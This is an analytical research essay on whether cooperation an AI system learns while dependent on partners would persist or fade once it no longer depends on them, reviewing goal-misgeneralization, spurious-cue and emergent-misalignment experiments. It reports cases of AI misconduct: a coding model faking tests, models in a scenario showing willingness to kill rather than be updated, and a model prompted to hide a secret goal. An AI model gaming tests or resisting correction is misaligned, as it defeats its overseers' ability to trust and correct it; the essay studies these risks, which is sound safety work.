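In the behavioral selection model, reward strengthens whichever patterns produced the rewarded behaviour, so a pattern that is active only in a narrow range of contexts needs to correlate with reward only in that range. If every request in training came from a supplier, the pattern "lend when a supplier asks" would be strengthened whenever lending was rewarded, and being inactive in other contexts would not weaken it.

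This shows that a conditional pattern could survive training, but the general pattern could survive just as well. Counting the possible conditions is a weak way to choose between them unless the learner is equally likely to arrive at each one. If ten features accompanied every rewarded action, lending could depend on any of 1,024 combinations of them, and only the empty combination makes lending unconditional. Half of the combinations include any given feature, such as a sign of dependence. But gradient training gives no reason to assume that the combinations are equally likely. The two-weight learner, for example, always stops at one point, which depends on where it started and how salient the cue is.

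The behavioral selection model treats such influences as an implicit prior, meaning everything apart from selection by behaviour that makes some patterns likelier than others. Barzdukas and colleagues show mathematically how much a prior can matter when rewards are tied. They consider a system that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only how often it uses each one. Each policy has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Gradient ascent on expected reward raises the score at a rate of

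current probability of the policy × (its reward − the average reward).

When two policies both earn the maximum reward, the more likely one gains probability faster. The ratio of its probability to the other's provably keeps growing throughout training, provided some third policy earns less.

Suppose the assistant begins with a 70% chance of following "never lend", 20% for "lend to anyone" and 10% for "lend to suppliers". By the time it lends on 98% of supplier requests, these probabilities have become about 2%, 89% and 9%. "Lend to anyone" was twice as likely as "lend to suppliers" and is now ten times as likely, although both policies always earned the same reward. If these two policies had started with each other's probabilities, the assistant would end up lending to only 9% of non-suppliers. Real networks are more complicated because their policies share parameters and change during training,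 but the example shows that two policies can earn equal reward without being equally likely to be learned.

### Drives that fit typical conditions

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would be catastrophic, reach a related conclusion from observed behaviour. Their web page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* contrasts an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose stranger drives happen to make it helpful under typical conditions. Both would behave well in ordinary use, so they look to edge cases. These include a coding model that faked tests and a hypothetical scenario in which nine out of ten models showed, or acted out, a willingness to kill a person rather than be updated.

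These cases are evidence that good behaviour under ordinary conditions may not extend to unusual ones, but they do little to show that dependence on other people is the condition that matters. When a model faced an update it did not want, its dependence was especially obvious, yet cooperation broke down.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare AI training to evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes and yet produced a species that invented birth control. The comparison supports the claim that training instils stand-ins for whatever it selects. But humans still desired sex after contraception separated it from reproduction. An assistant that resembled them in this way would keep lending after lending had stopped being useful. Ngo and colleagues give a similar example. Humans evolved to seek the approval of local peers, and grow up seeking it, but many now seek it from strangers across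 the world or from later generations, on whom they hardly depend. In both examples, a drive persisted or spread beyond its original benefit, so the analogy with evolution supports lasting cooperation at least as much as fading cooperation.

### Whether an unconditional rule is the default

One argument that cooperation will last is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions. Ngo and colleagues suggest that goals with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent, so "follow instructions" would be easier to learn than "follow instructions in English". They cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. By the same reasoning, "lend" should be easier to learn than "lend to suppliers".

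However, which rule is simpler depends on the concepts available, because a restriction adds no complexity when it is already part of the feature that triggers the behaviour. If a network has one feature for requests and another for suppliers, lending to everyone needs one feature and lending only to suppliers needs two. If it instead has one feature for requests from suppliers and another for requests from customers, lending only to suppliers needs one feature and lending to everyone needs both.

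Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, provide evidence that representation affects how far a trained tendency spreads. They fine-tuned language models on narrowly harmful material, such as bad medical advice, which is known to make models give harmful answers on other subjects. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the models gave less harmful answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. The same correlation was close to zero in the original models. Changing the format of the same training content from advice to code completion roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers.

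How readily the assistant's lending spreads between suppliers and non-suppliers therefore depends largely on how far apart the model places the two groups before it earns any reward. Their requests are similar in wording and purpose, which should help lending spread. But a model that sharply distinguishes parties that can hurt it from parties that can't might keep the groups far apart. Developers could in principle measure this distance before training, although Li and colleagues studied harmfulness and supervised fine-tuning, so the same relation may not hold for rewarded cooperation.

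Another argument for lasting cooperation is that a system trained only with the cue present has had no practice in reacting to its absence. No update rewarded the assistant for keeping its time when a non-supplier asked, so it is unlikely to have learned a habit of refusing non-suppliers. Cooperation can still fade without such a habit. An assistant that was inclined to hoard its time before training may return to hoarding if little of its training carries over.

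If the cue never varied during training, the learner may acquire little of the behaviour in a general form. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) suggest that if a prompt included in every training example comes to elicit a trait strongly enough, training no longer needs to teach a more general version of it. This agrees with the two-weight model, where updates shrink as the rewarded behaviour approaches certainty, whatever produced it. In *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues similarly observe that a prompt shared by all the examples leaves it unclear when a trait should appear, and that wanted traits can weaken under ordinary prompts. However, in one of the seven set-ups that Riché and Warncke tried, irrelevant prompts made the trained traits generalise better.

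### Diverse training

General patterns have an advantage when training includes many different tasks, because every task can strengthen them. Let p be the probability that a system uses some general pattern on a task, and let g and h be its expected reward when it does and when it relies on a local habit instead. Its expected reward is pg + (1 − p)h, and the gradient with respect to the log-odds of p is

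p(1 − p)(g − h).

Suppose there are N similar tasks, and a fraction t of each update to the general pattern carries over to every other task. The pattern then grows 1 + (N − 1)t times as fast. With 100 tasks and t = 0.1, that is about 11 times as fast, while a habit that carries nothing over grows no faster than before. The general pattern must still get more reward than the local habits for long enough to become common. If it starts out rare, p(1 − p) is tiny, and the habits may close the gap between g and h before the pattern has grown. So the rarer the pattern is at the start, the more varied the training it needs.

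Training on many tasks should favor general patterns over a habit tied to one office's word for its suppliers. But "cooperate with those I depend on" is also a general pattern. If the system depended on others in every task, each task strengthened this pattern as much as it strengthened unconditional cooperation, and both handle a new task equally well.

Adding one cue to the two-weight learner illustrates the difference. Suppose each office has its own label for suppliers and dependence is a separate feature, both with salience 3. Increasing the number of training offices from one to 100 raises the assistant's lending in an unfamiliar office from 89% to 98% if it still depends on others there, but only from 55% to 60% if it depends on nobody. Diverse training removes conditions that differ between tasks, and dependence doesn't differ unless someone deliberately varies it.

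Brown and Young found that agents whose training goals had included a greater number of colours and shapes later pursued a wider range of objects. But colour and shape were also the features that distinguished the test objects in their mazes. Training on a thousand new kinds of analysis, all carried out for suppliers, would not be comparable, because who the analysis was for would never vary.

### Characters learned from human text

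The argument from pretraining is that a language model does not have to learn cooperation from rewarded actions, because it has already learned from human text what a cooperative person is like. According to Marks and colleagues, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example makes the assistant more like a character who would respond that way. If a generous colleague would lend to suppliers, rewarding such lending should strengthen generosity in general, including towards people who have nothing to offer.

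Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, found a similarly broad change in the opposite direction. They rewarded a language model for maximising its payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It also became more selfish in other tasks, including the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. A narrow reward had therefore changed how the model treated someone with no power over it. Their result does not establish that generosity spreads as readily as selfishness.

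Both a generous colleague and a shrewd one would lend to a supplier. If we take the idea of characters literally, training resembles Bayesian updating, in which evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose a generous character grants 95% of requests from anyone, while a shrewd one grants 95% of requests from those it depends on and 10% of the rest. If the model starts with a 70% probability of generosity, rewarded loans to suppliers would leave it at 70%, however many there are, and the assistant would grant about 70% of requests from non-suppliers. A single rewarded loan to a non-supplier would raise the probability of generosity to 96%.

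Experiments on training prompts support the idea that circumstances change what an action implies. Training a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned, but Marks and colleagues note that this does not happen when the user explicitly asks for insecure code in the training prompts. Writing it on request is weak evidence of malice, much as lending to someone who controls your data is weak evidence of generosity. Part of the effect may have a simpler cause, since Riché and Warncke found that irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed traits too.

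Models can draw on the many accounts in human text of people who cooperated until they gained power, and on the many stories about AI systems that did the same. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that later training had encouraged this goal. So pretraining supplies both a broad concept of cooperation and a familiar character who abandons it. Released models also differ in their disposition to cooperate. In the games covered by *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, average cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, and the developer was the best predictor.

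The character-based account may itself be incomplete. Li and colleagues compared their fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. The prompted models showed no relation between harmfulness and distance from the training data, which suggests that fine-tuning does something other than switch the model to a different character. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space matters* also raises doubt about whether characters from pretraining survive very large-scale reinforcement learning, but is otherwise hopeful about them. It argues that reward constrains a system's motivations even less than its actions, so developers may be able to choose the motivation behind a rewarded behaviour without giving up any reward. They could try to make the assistant understand its lending as help rather than payment while every request still came from a supplier.

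### Partners that adapt

All these arguments treat cooperation as a property of one policy. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) reject that view and define cooperation as the process by which parties who affect one another settle into one of several possible stable arrangements. They argue that training a system against partners that never respond cannot produce this process. If the assistant lends to anyone, other programs may learn to request more time than they can use, and the company may then restrict lending. An unconditional policy could therefore lead to less cooperation than one that lends only where both sides need something.

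Their objection does not settle which features reward ties lending to, and if the assistant learned to lend only when it depends on its partners, that would still be a problem in the setting they describe. But they do identify something else that constant training conditions hide. The assistant's need for its partners and their reactions to its lending both stayed the same throughout training, and both may change at once in the new office.

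## Experiments with image classifiers and game-playing agents

Theory leaves open whether a learner will rely on the feature its designers intended or on another that occurred alongside it. Experimenters can find out by training a system where two features occur together and then testing it where they don't. Much of the early evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. Game-playing agents are more like the assistant, because they choose actions and learn from reward.

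### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. Researchers now widely use the resulting Waterbirds dataset to test whether a classifier relies on the bird or the background. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training pictures appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test pictures, half of each type appears on water and half on land. A network that ignored the bird could therefore score 95% in training but only 50% in testing.

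Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network until it classified every training picture correctly. Its accuracy averaged 97.3% on new pictures mixed in the training proportions, but was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This worst-group accuracy is the usual measure of how far a classifier relies on a misleading feature.

The network apparently reached its perfect training score by learning to go by the background first and then picking up many of the exceptions one by one. When training stopped early, average accuracy on new pictures was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7% on new pictures and 7.1% on the training pictures. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, contained 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, few enough for a large network to memorise. Training that concentrated on whichever group was doing worst raised worst-group accuracy to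 86.0% if it also stopped early. If it continued until the network fitted every picture, worst-group accuracy was only 76.9%, because by then the exceptions produced no errors to correct.

One reason classifiers rely on the background is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). That paper analyses a simplified network in which one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some of them, and proves that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. This happens because classifiers learn mainly from their mistakes. Under the usual training objective, an example's pull on the network's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A picture that the network gets right with 98% probability therefore pulls only a twenty-fifth as hard as it did at 50%. Once the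 network can classify most pictures by their background, it learns little more from them about birds.

Gradient starvation can stop a network from using a feature at all. In an example from *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly made a straight boundary possible, and the network then used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not change this. The word "supplier" at the start of every message might similarly starve a subtler feature, such as a sender's explanation of what the time is for, particularly if only some messages contained one.

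A network may contain a feature that has little influence on its answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) builds on this idea. According to *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023), the method assumes that ordinary training learns the intended features well enough. It therefore refits only the final layer, which combines features into an answer, on a small dataset in which every group is equally common. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert also examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

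The method also needs examples that break the correlation. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, obtained a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 74.9% with ordinary training and 90.7% with last-layer retraining. When they removed the 240 training pictures in which bird and background did not match, about 5% of the total, accuracy fell to 33.4% with ordinary training and 15.1% with last-layer retraining. Adding irrelevant variety, by blending pictures together and altering their colours, lowered the accuracy of ordinary training further, to 15.9%.

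Roder and Schweighofer did succeed by creating the missing exceptions artificially. They roughly marked the bird in 287 pictures, trained a second network to find birds in the rest, and pasted the birds onto one another's backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose to about 92% without any natural exceptions. The remedy requires someone who knows which feature to vary and can vary it without disturbing the task.

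Large pretrained models can also rely on backgrounds. CLIP, a general model of images and text that received no training on Waterbirds, scored 31.5% on its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a newer model that can follow instructions, scored 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background and much lower without that instruction. However, CLIP beat every specially trained classifier in most conditions on a dataset of dog breeds, so a pretrained model's reliance on backgrounds varies considerably with the subject of the images.

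In Waterbirds, unlike in the assistant's training, the cue varied. Even with the 240 exceptions removed, half the classifier's task consisted of landbirds on land, so training taught the network to respond to land by answering "landbird". An assistant that had encountered only suppliers in training would have learned no particular response to anyone else, so the classifier results probably exaggerate how badly it would do.

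### Coins and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was the only source of reward. The coin always stood against a wall at the far end of the level, and the agents learned to run right instead of fetching it. They trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million steps. The variety of obstacles and enemies made them skilful without teaching them what the reward was for. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made this failure much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

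It is less clear whether the coin influenced agents that had never seen it moved. An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes by chance, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible one. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than this estimate implied, which suggests that it attracted them a little. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment using another algorithm and a network with memory, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

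The amount of variation a learner needs also differs from task to task. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make an agent fetch it from anywhere. Langosco and colleagues tried something similar with a maze in which the cheese had always been in the top right-hand corner. When they varied its position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. Heading for the corner still works tolerably when the cheese is only a few squares away from it. Similarly, if training only slightly reduced the assistant's dependence on its suppliers, lending only to suppliers might remain almost as profitable as before.

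Even one agent can rely on different proxies in different parts of its network. The algorithm used here, PPO, trains an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that predicts future reward. The critic predicted high reward near the end of the level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was present. Langosco and colleagues then made the final wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got that far. The critic had come to rely on the wall, while the actor relied on the direction. Someone who examined only a system's reward predictions could therefore be wrong about what triggered its behaviour.

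In Langosco and colleagues' game of keys and chests, an agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest takes one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still tended to collect all of them before it opened the last chests, which delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which were displayed in the corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happened more often than opening chests.

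If the assistant's lending earned reward because it kept the data coming, it resembles collecting keys. On this evidence, the assistant could keep lending after the data is no longer needed, as the agent in Shah and colleagues' game kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

To distinguish this kind of persistence from confusion, Langosco and colleagues propose comparing whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by an arbitrary rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. They tested this on simulated paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for the path of a policy that had memorised a single route and wandered when it started elsewhere. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

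### Following a partner

None of these games contains anybody to cooperate with. The closest thing to a social cue appears in a task described by Shah and colleagues, in which an agent had to cross a three-dimensional landscape and visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. The agent earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order was sometimes present, and it could vanish partway through an episode. The agent learned to follow the bot and remember the route, although following earned no reward in itself.

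They then replaced the guide with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the bot just as closely, collected repeated penalties, and scored far below an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it had evidence that the route was wrong. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the paper that introduced the agent, reports that the agent repeated an incorrect route after the bot had gone. When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, but scored much higher than when it competently followed a bad guide.

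The partner was sometimes absent during training, but its reliability never varied. The agent therefore never had to learn to tell good guides from bad ones, and seeing a partner was enough to make it follow. Its developers suggest training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns whom to copy. Most demonstrations of goal misgeneralization use training set-ups designed to produce it. This agent came from a project with a different purpose, so it is better evidence that such failures arise without being engineered. However, its developers had also trained it to predict the partner's location, which probably made it pay unusually close attention to the partner.

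The agent's following was not cooperation, because the bot gained nothing from it. The agent also erred by following too much, which is the opposite of cooperation that fades. One would expect this error from a cue-conditioned policy when the cue remains after the benefit ends.

A language model made a comparable mistake about needing help. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns. But every example had required a question, and the model still asked one, such as "What's 6?", when a sum had no unknowns. Because this involved no gradient update, it shows how a model extends a pattern in its prompt and is only indirect evidence of what reward would do.

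### Correlations that an agent creates for itself

In the experiments so far, designers or other bots determined which features went together, but an agent's own behaviour can also do this. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it with a small maze. At the start the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it must then travel right to the goal of the same colour. It gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for reaching the wrong one, and loses a small amount for every step. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has learned to take the upper path after one colour and the lower path after the other, it no longer needs to, because it can choose the goal from its position.

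That correlation exists only because of the agent's habit. Suau and colleagues express this by comparing the reward that follows a situation when the agent has got there by its usual route with the reward when something has put it there regardless of how it would normally behave. An agent that reaches the green goal by habit always gets +1, but one placed there at random may get +1 or −1, depending on a signal that its position no longer reveals. A representation is confounded when two such rewards differ. To test for the effect, they added a patch of ice that made the agent slide from one path to the other, and it could no longer choose the correct goal.

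Early in training, agents trained with PPO improved on both the ordinary maze and the icy one. As they settled into a fixed route, their performance declined on the ice but stayed high on the ordinary maze. PPO learns only from what the current policy does, so an agent that has settled into a route soon trains only on that route. DQN, which also relearns from stored experience, avoided the decline when it stored 100,000 steps but not when it stored 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline. Random actions did not help in a second maze, where agents had learned to treat being near a door as a sign that they already carried the key.

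In a third maze, the agent could see everything it needed at every step, including which of two rows it was in. Because its best route never left the top row, it learned to ignore that input, and it failed when an obstacle forced it into the other row. The assistant could learn to ignore whether it depends on its partners in the same way. Suppose it could have gathered its own data during training but soon found it quicker to rely on suppliers. Every episode after that would contain suppliers, even though the designers had allowed for independence. Whether the assistant needed its partners would then be redundant information, and it might stop using it. If so, becoming independent would not change its lending. Alternatively, it might stop checking whether a sender has any use for the time, because its suppliers always do, and lend based on the label alone. Policy confounding could produce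 either simplification and gives no reason to expect one over the other.

All three mazes are toy environments, and Suau and colleagues leave open how often the effect occurs in realistic settings. They cite earlier studies in which agents in more complex environments used timers, their own posture or their previous actions to track their progress. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, lists five studies that report evidence of it. Developers usually train language models with methods related to PPO, so a system could plausibly learn mostly from its own routine.

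An agent can also change its circumstances by becoming more capable. Shah and colleagues placed one in a grid world where it earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. The agent learned continuously, and the world never reset. While the agent was clumsy, there were usually ten trees standing, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was skilful, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time. It recovered because a few trees still grew back from bare ground, and it eventually learned to leave trees alone when they were scarce. In versions without that minimum growth, it drove the trees extinct.

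This is the only experiment here in which the shift comes from the agent's own growing power. Restraint made no difference to the agent's reward while it was weak, so it hadn't learned restraint by the time restraint mattered. An assistant that was too dependent to exploit its partners might likewise become independent without having learned to hold back. But the argument about cooperation assumes that lending was rewarded from the start. It concerns learned cooperation that fades, whereas the tree experiment illustrates cooperation that was never learned.

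### The maze experiments

Most of these studies separate one pair of features and use a handful of agents. Brown and Young instead trained agents on many combinations to test whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue in new situations. In each episode, the agent moved around a new small maze, earning 1 point for reaching the goal object and losing 0.1 for every other step. The 12 goal objects combined three colours (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring).

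They first trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. The main analysis used these 96 copies and the 12 original agents, 108 in total. For the predictive model, they added 190 agents, bringing the total to 298. Most of the added agents had trained with a second object in the maze that gave no reward.

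Brown and Young tested the agents by putting two objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first, if either. They added one colour and two shapes that had never been goals, which gave them 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training had not rewarded choosing one object over the other in these pairs, so the agents might have behaved erratically.

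Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating, so that the difference between two objects' scores predicts how often the agent chooses one over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices in the rest. Across all agents, the object with the higher score was the one the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This excludes near-ties, in which the two choice rates differed by less than ten percentage points. The agents had acquired something like a consistent ranking of objects, most of which they had never been trained to reach. Such preferences are a more worrying basis for misgeneralization than random behaviour, because an agent can act on them competently.

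#### Salience depends on the company a feature keeps

Shape generally counted for more than colour. A cross was the most influential feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the least. But the credit a feature received also depended on the feature it was paired with, as in the two-weight model. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. In Brown and Young's fitted model, with weights starting at zero, redness accounts for 33% of the value of a red cross and 56% of the value of a red diamond.

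The order of salience also varies between experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, favouring colour over shape, in 89% of 102 trials. Both studies used PPO and networks that process images in a similar way, but the drawings, network size and length of training all differed. Nobody could have predicted from one study which feature the agent would favour in the other. It is even less certain whether a language model finds a partner's power more salient than the partner's need.

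#### What early training leaves behind

Agents trained in two stages kept values from the first stage after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses, but it also kept a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the red cross did not have. Brown and Young found this pattern on average across the two-stage agents by comparing agents whose first goal had a given feature with agents trained the same way except that the first goal had a different feature instead.

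Blue diamonds never appeared in the second stage, so that training never penalized the agent for pursuing them. The result shows that a preference can survive training on something else, but not that it would survive training directed against it. In the assistant's case, an early habit of generosity towards everyone could survive long training with suppliers alone, but so could an early habit of hoarding.

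When two successive goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's other feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses much less than one trained on the red cross from the beginning. The two-weight model predicts this blocking, and the learning curves support it. Agents usually did worse for a while when the goal changed, but some whose new goal contained a familiar feature did not. A system that already cooperated because of some cue might show the same smooth progress, which developers could mistake for success.

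For the same reason, the order of training mattered when two goals shared a feature. The preference for crosses was often much weaker if the cross came second in training. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

#### Sums and switches

Latent policy gradients, a method for simulating training, predicts an agent's ranking from its training history and from 57 settings shared by all the agents. It correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 79% of clear cases, excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, compared with 72% for a version given only the last stage of training. It also generalized to more complicated training histories than those it was fitted to. With settings fitted only to agents trained once, its prediction error for agents trained twice was 0.185, about half the 0.378 from treating every outcome as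 equally likely.

Brown and Young's figures can be used to check roughly how much switch-like behaviour the method misses by adding up the values of colour and shape. Treating all outcomes as equally likely gave an error of 0.368 over all the agents. Fitting a separate score to every object for every agent reduced the error to 0.092, while adding up fitted scores for colour and shape reduced it to 0.125, about 88% of the improvement from separate scores. The remaining 12% may reflect combinations that agents value more, or less, than the sum of their parts. If the same held for lending, removing a sign of dependence would usually weaken cooperation without abolishing it.

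That inference goes well beyond the data, which come from one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze. Other networks might give colours and shapes very different weights, as the yellow gem suggests. Each agent was also trained only once, so individual results, such as that of the agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, might have been different on a second run. The averages are more reliable because they combine many agents with similar histories.

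### Losing the cue and losing the benefit

For most of the agents described here, a behaviour stopped being useful while its cue remained. The keys, the right-hand end of the level and the partner were all still there, and the agents kept responding to them. This suggests that a cooperative habit would continue after the dependence ended, as long as the office looked the same.

The argument that a trained response fades without its cues rests on tests that remove a feature. Learners respond less to a waterbird shown without water, or to a cross that is no longer red, and the size of the drop depends on how much credit the missing feature received in training. However, none of these learners had to represent its own dependence on others.

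None of these experiments rewarded an agent for helping a partner that could withhold something from it, and then varied the partner's power separately from the visible signs of that power. The agents also started from random weights, so they lacked the dispositions and the concepts of power and need that a language model already has when reinforcement learning begins.

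## Experiments that plant cues in language model training

Researchers can test whether a language model ties its behaviour to an irrelevant cue, despite the concepts and habits it already has, by planting the cue in its training data and then testing the model with and without it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues studied needless web searches this way in *Spurious Tool Use*, and Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied harmful answers in *Conditional misalignment*.

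### Searching because of a tag

Yang and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. Half of the 1,000 training questions were factual, which web searches usually helped answer, and half were maths problems, which usually called for running code. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever tools it had used.

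In each training run, all the factual questions contained the same added text, and none of the maths problems did. The text was a label resembling an entry in a web index, the word "REFERENCE", or an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags. None of these indicates whether a question needs a search, but in training they appeared on exactly the questions where searching was rewarded.

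Yang and colleagues then gave the model new maths problems, each once with the tag and once without, and subtracted the search rate without the tag from the rate with it. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the difference is the effect of the tag. A high search rate alone would not have shown this effect, because the model might have searched just as often without the tag.

| Tag on factual questions in training | Searches on harder maths problems, with and without the tag | Searches on easier maths problems, with and without the tag |
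|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| Instruction about answer tags | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |
| The word "REFERENCE" | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |

The largest effect was 39.2 percentage points. A tag changed the search rate by less than 2 points in a model trained on the same questions without tags, and by less than half a point in the original model. The tags therefore had almost no effect until training paired them with rewarded searches.

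Reward did little to discourage the needless searches, because the model could ignore what it found and still answer correctly. With the web-index label, it searched on 40% of the easier problems and got 83.0% of them right, compared with 84.4% without the label. Anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the extra searches. The instruction about answer tags reduced accuracy more, from 93.4% to 81.6% on the easier problems.

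### Why only one tool acquired a cue

Yang and colleagues also reversed the experiment. They put tags that suggest programming, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, on the maths problems, and then measured how often the model used Python needlessly on factual questions. Two of the three tags changed this rate by less than a point on questions like those in training. The third raised it by 5.2 points, but also by 4.1 points in a model trained without that tag.

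Over 30 training steps, the model's accuracy on new factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a cue becomes attached to a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool well. They add that agents may therefore become more susceptible to such shortcuts as they become more capable.

This is probably because a policy gradient pushes towards an action in proportion to how much the action raises the expected reward. Searching made correct answers to factual questions much more likely, so training pushed strongly towards searching and could also link it to the tag. If running code hardly improved the model's chances on maths, training would have pushed only weakly towards running code and done little to link it to the tag. By the same reasoning, lending would have to make a real difference to the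 assistant's reward before training could link it to signs of dependence.

This explanation rests on a comparison of only two tasks, with one training run per condition, and the tasks differ in other ways besides how well the model learned them. A stronger test would train the model until it also improved at maths and check whether the programming tags then took effect.

### Meaning and reliability

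The tags that worked were also related to searching. To separate meaning from competence, Yang and colleagues swapped the tags, putting the programming tags on the factual questions. The model learned to search as before, and the programming tags predicted just as reliably that searching would be rewarded. Yet they raised needless searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. Putting the search-related tags on the maths problems did not clearly increase needless Python use either.

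A second reinforcement learning experiment measured the effect of a cue's meaning more finely, and found that meaningless cues can gain influence over a model, though much less than meaningful ones. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for matching people's ratings of image quality. They added a line of text to each prompt, and one version of the line accompanied highly rated images about 90% of the time. After training, they showed the model the same images with each version. An arbitrary letter, A or B, shifted its ratings by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, and the length of an irrelevant passage shifted them by 0.59. A statement that the image came from a good or bad source, or an unverified preliminary rating, shifted them by almost 1.4.

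Before reinforcement learning, the model already responded to the two meaningful cues, with shifts of 0.24 and 0.82 points. When Li and colleagues trained it with randomly shuffled cues, every shift fell below 0.01. Earlier training can therefore make a model sensitive to a cue, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that sensitivity or nearly erase it, depending on whether the cue predicts reward.

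The condition with no cue is the most relevant to the argument about cooperation. Li and colleagues measured accuracy by the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's. Without a cue, a model trained with a meaningless cue scored about 0.82, as did the model trained with shuffled cues. Models trained with meaningful cues scored 0.78 and 0.76, well above the untrained model's 0.61, so they lost only part of what they had learned when the cue was removed. Signs of dependence are meaningful in the same way. Language models are trained on many accounts of people obliging those who could hurt them, so "this sender controls your data" is a more natural reason to cooperate than an arbitrary letter.

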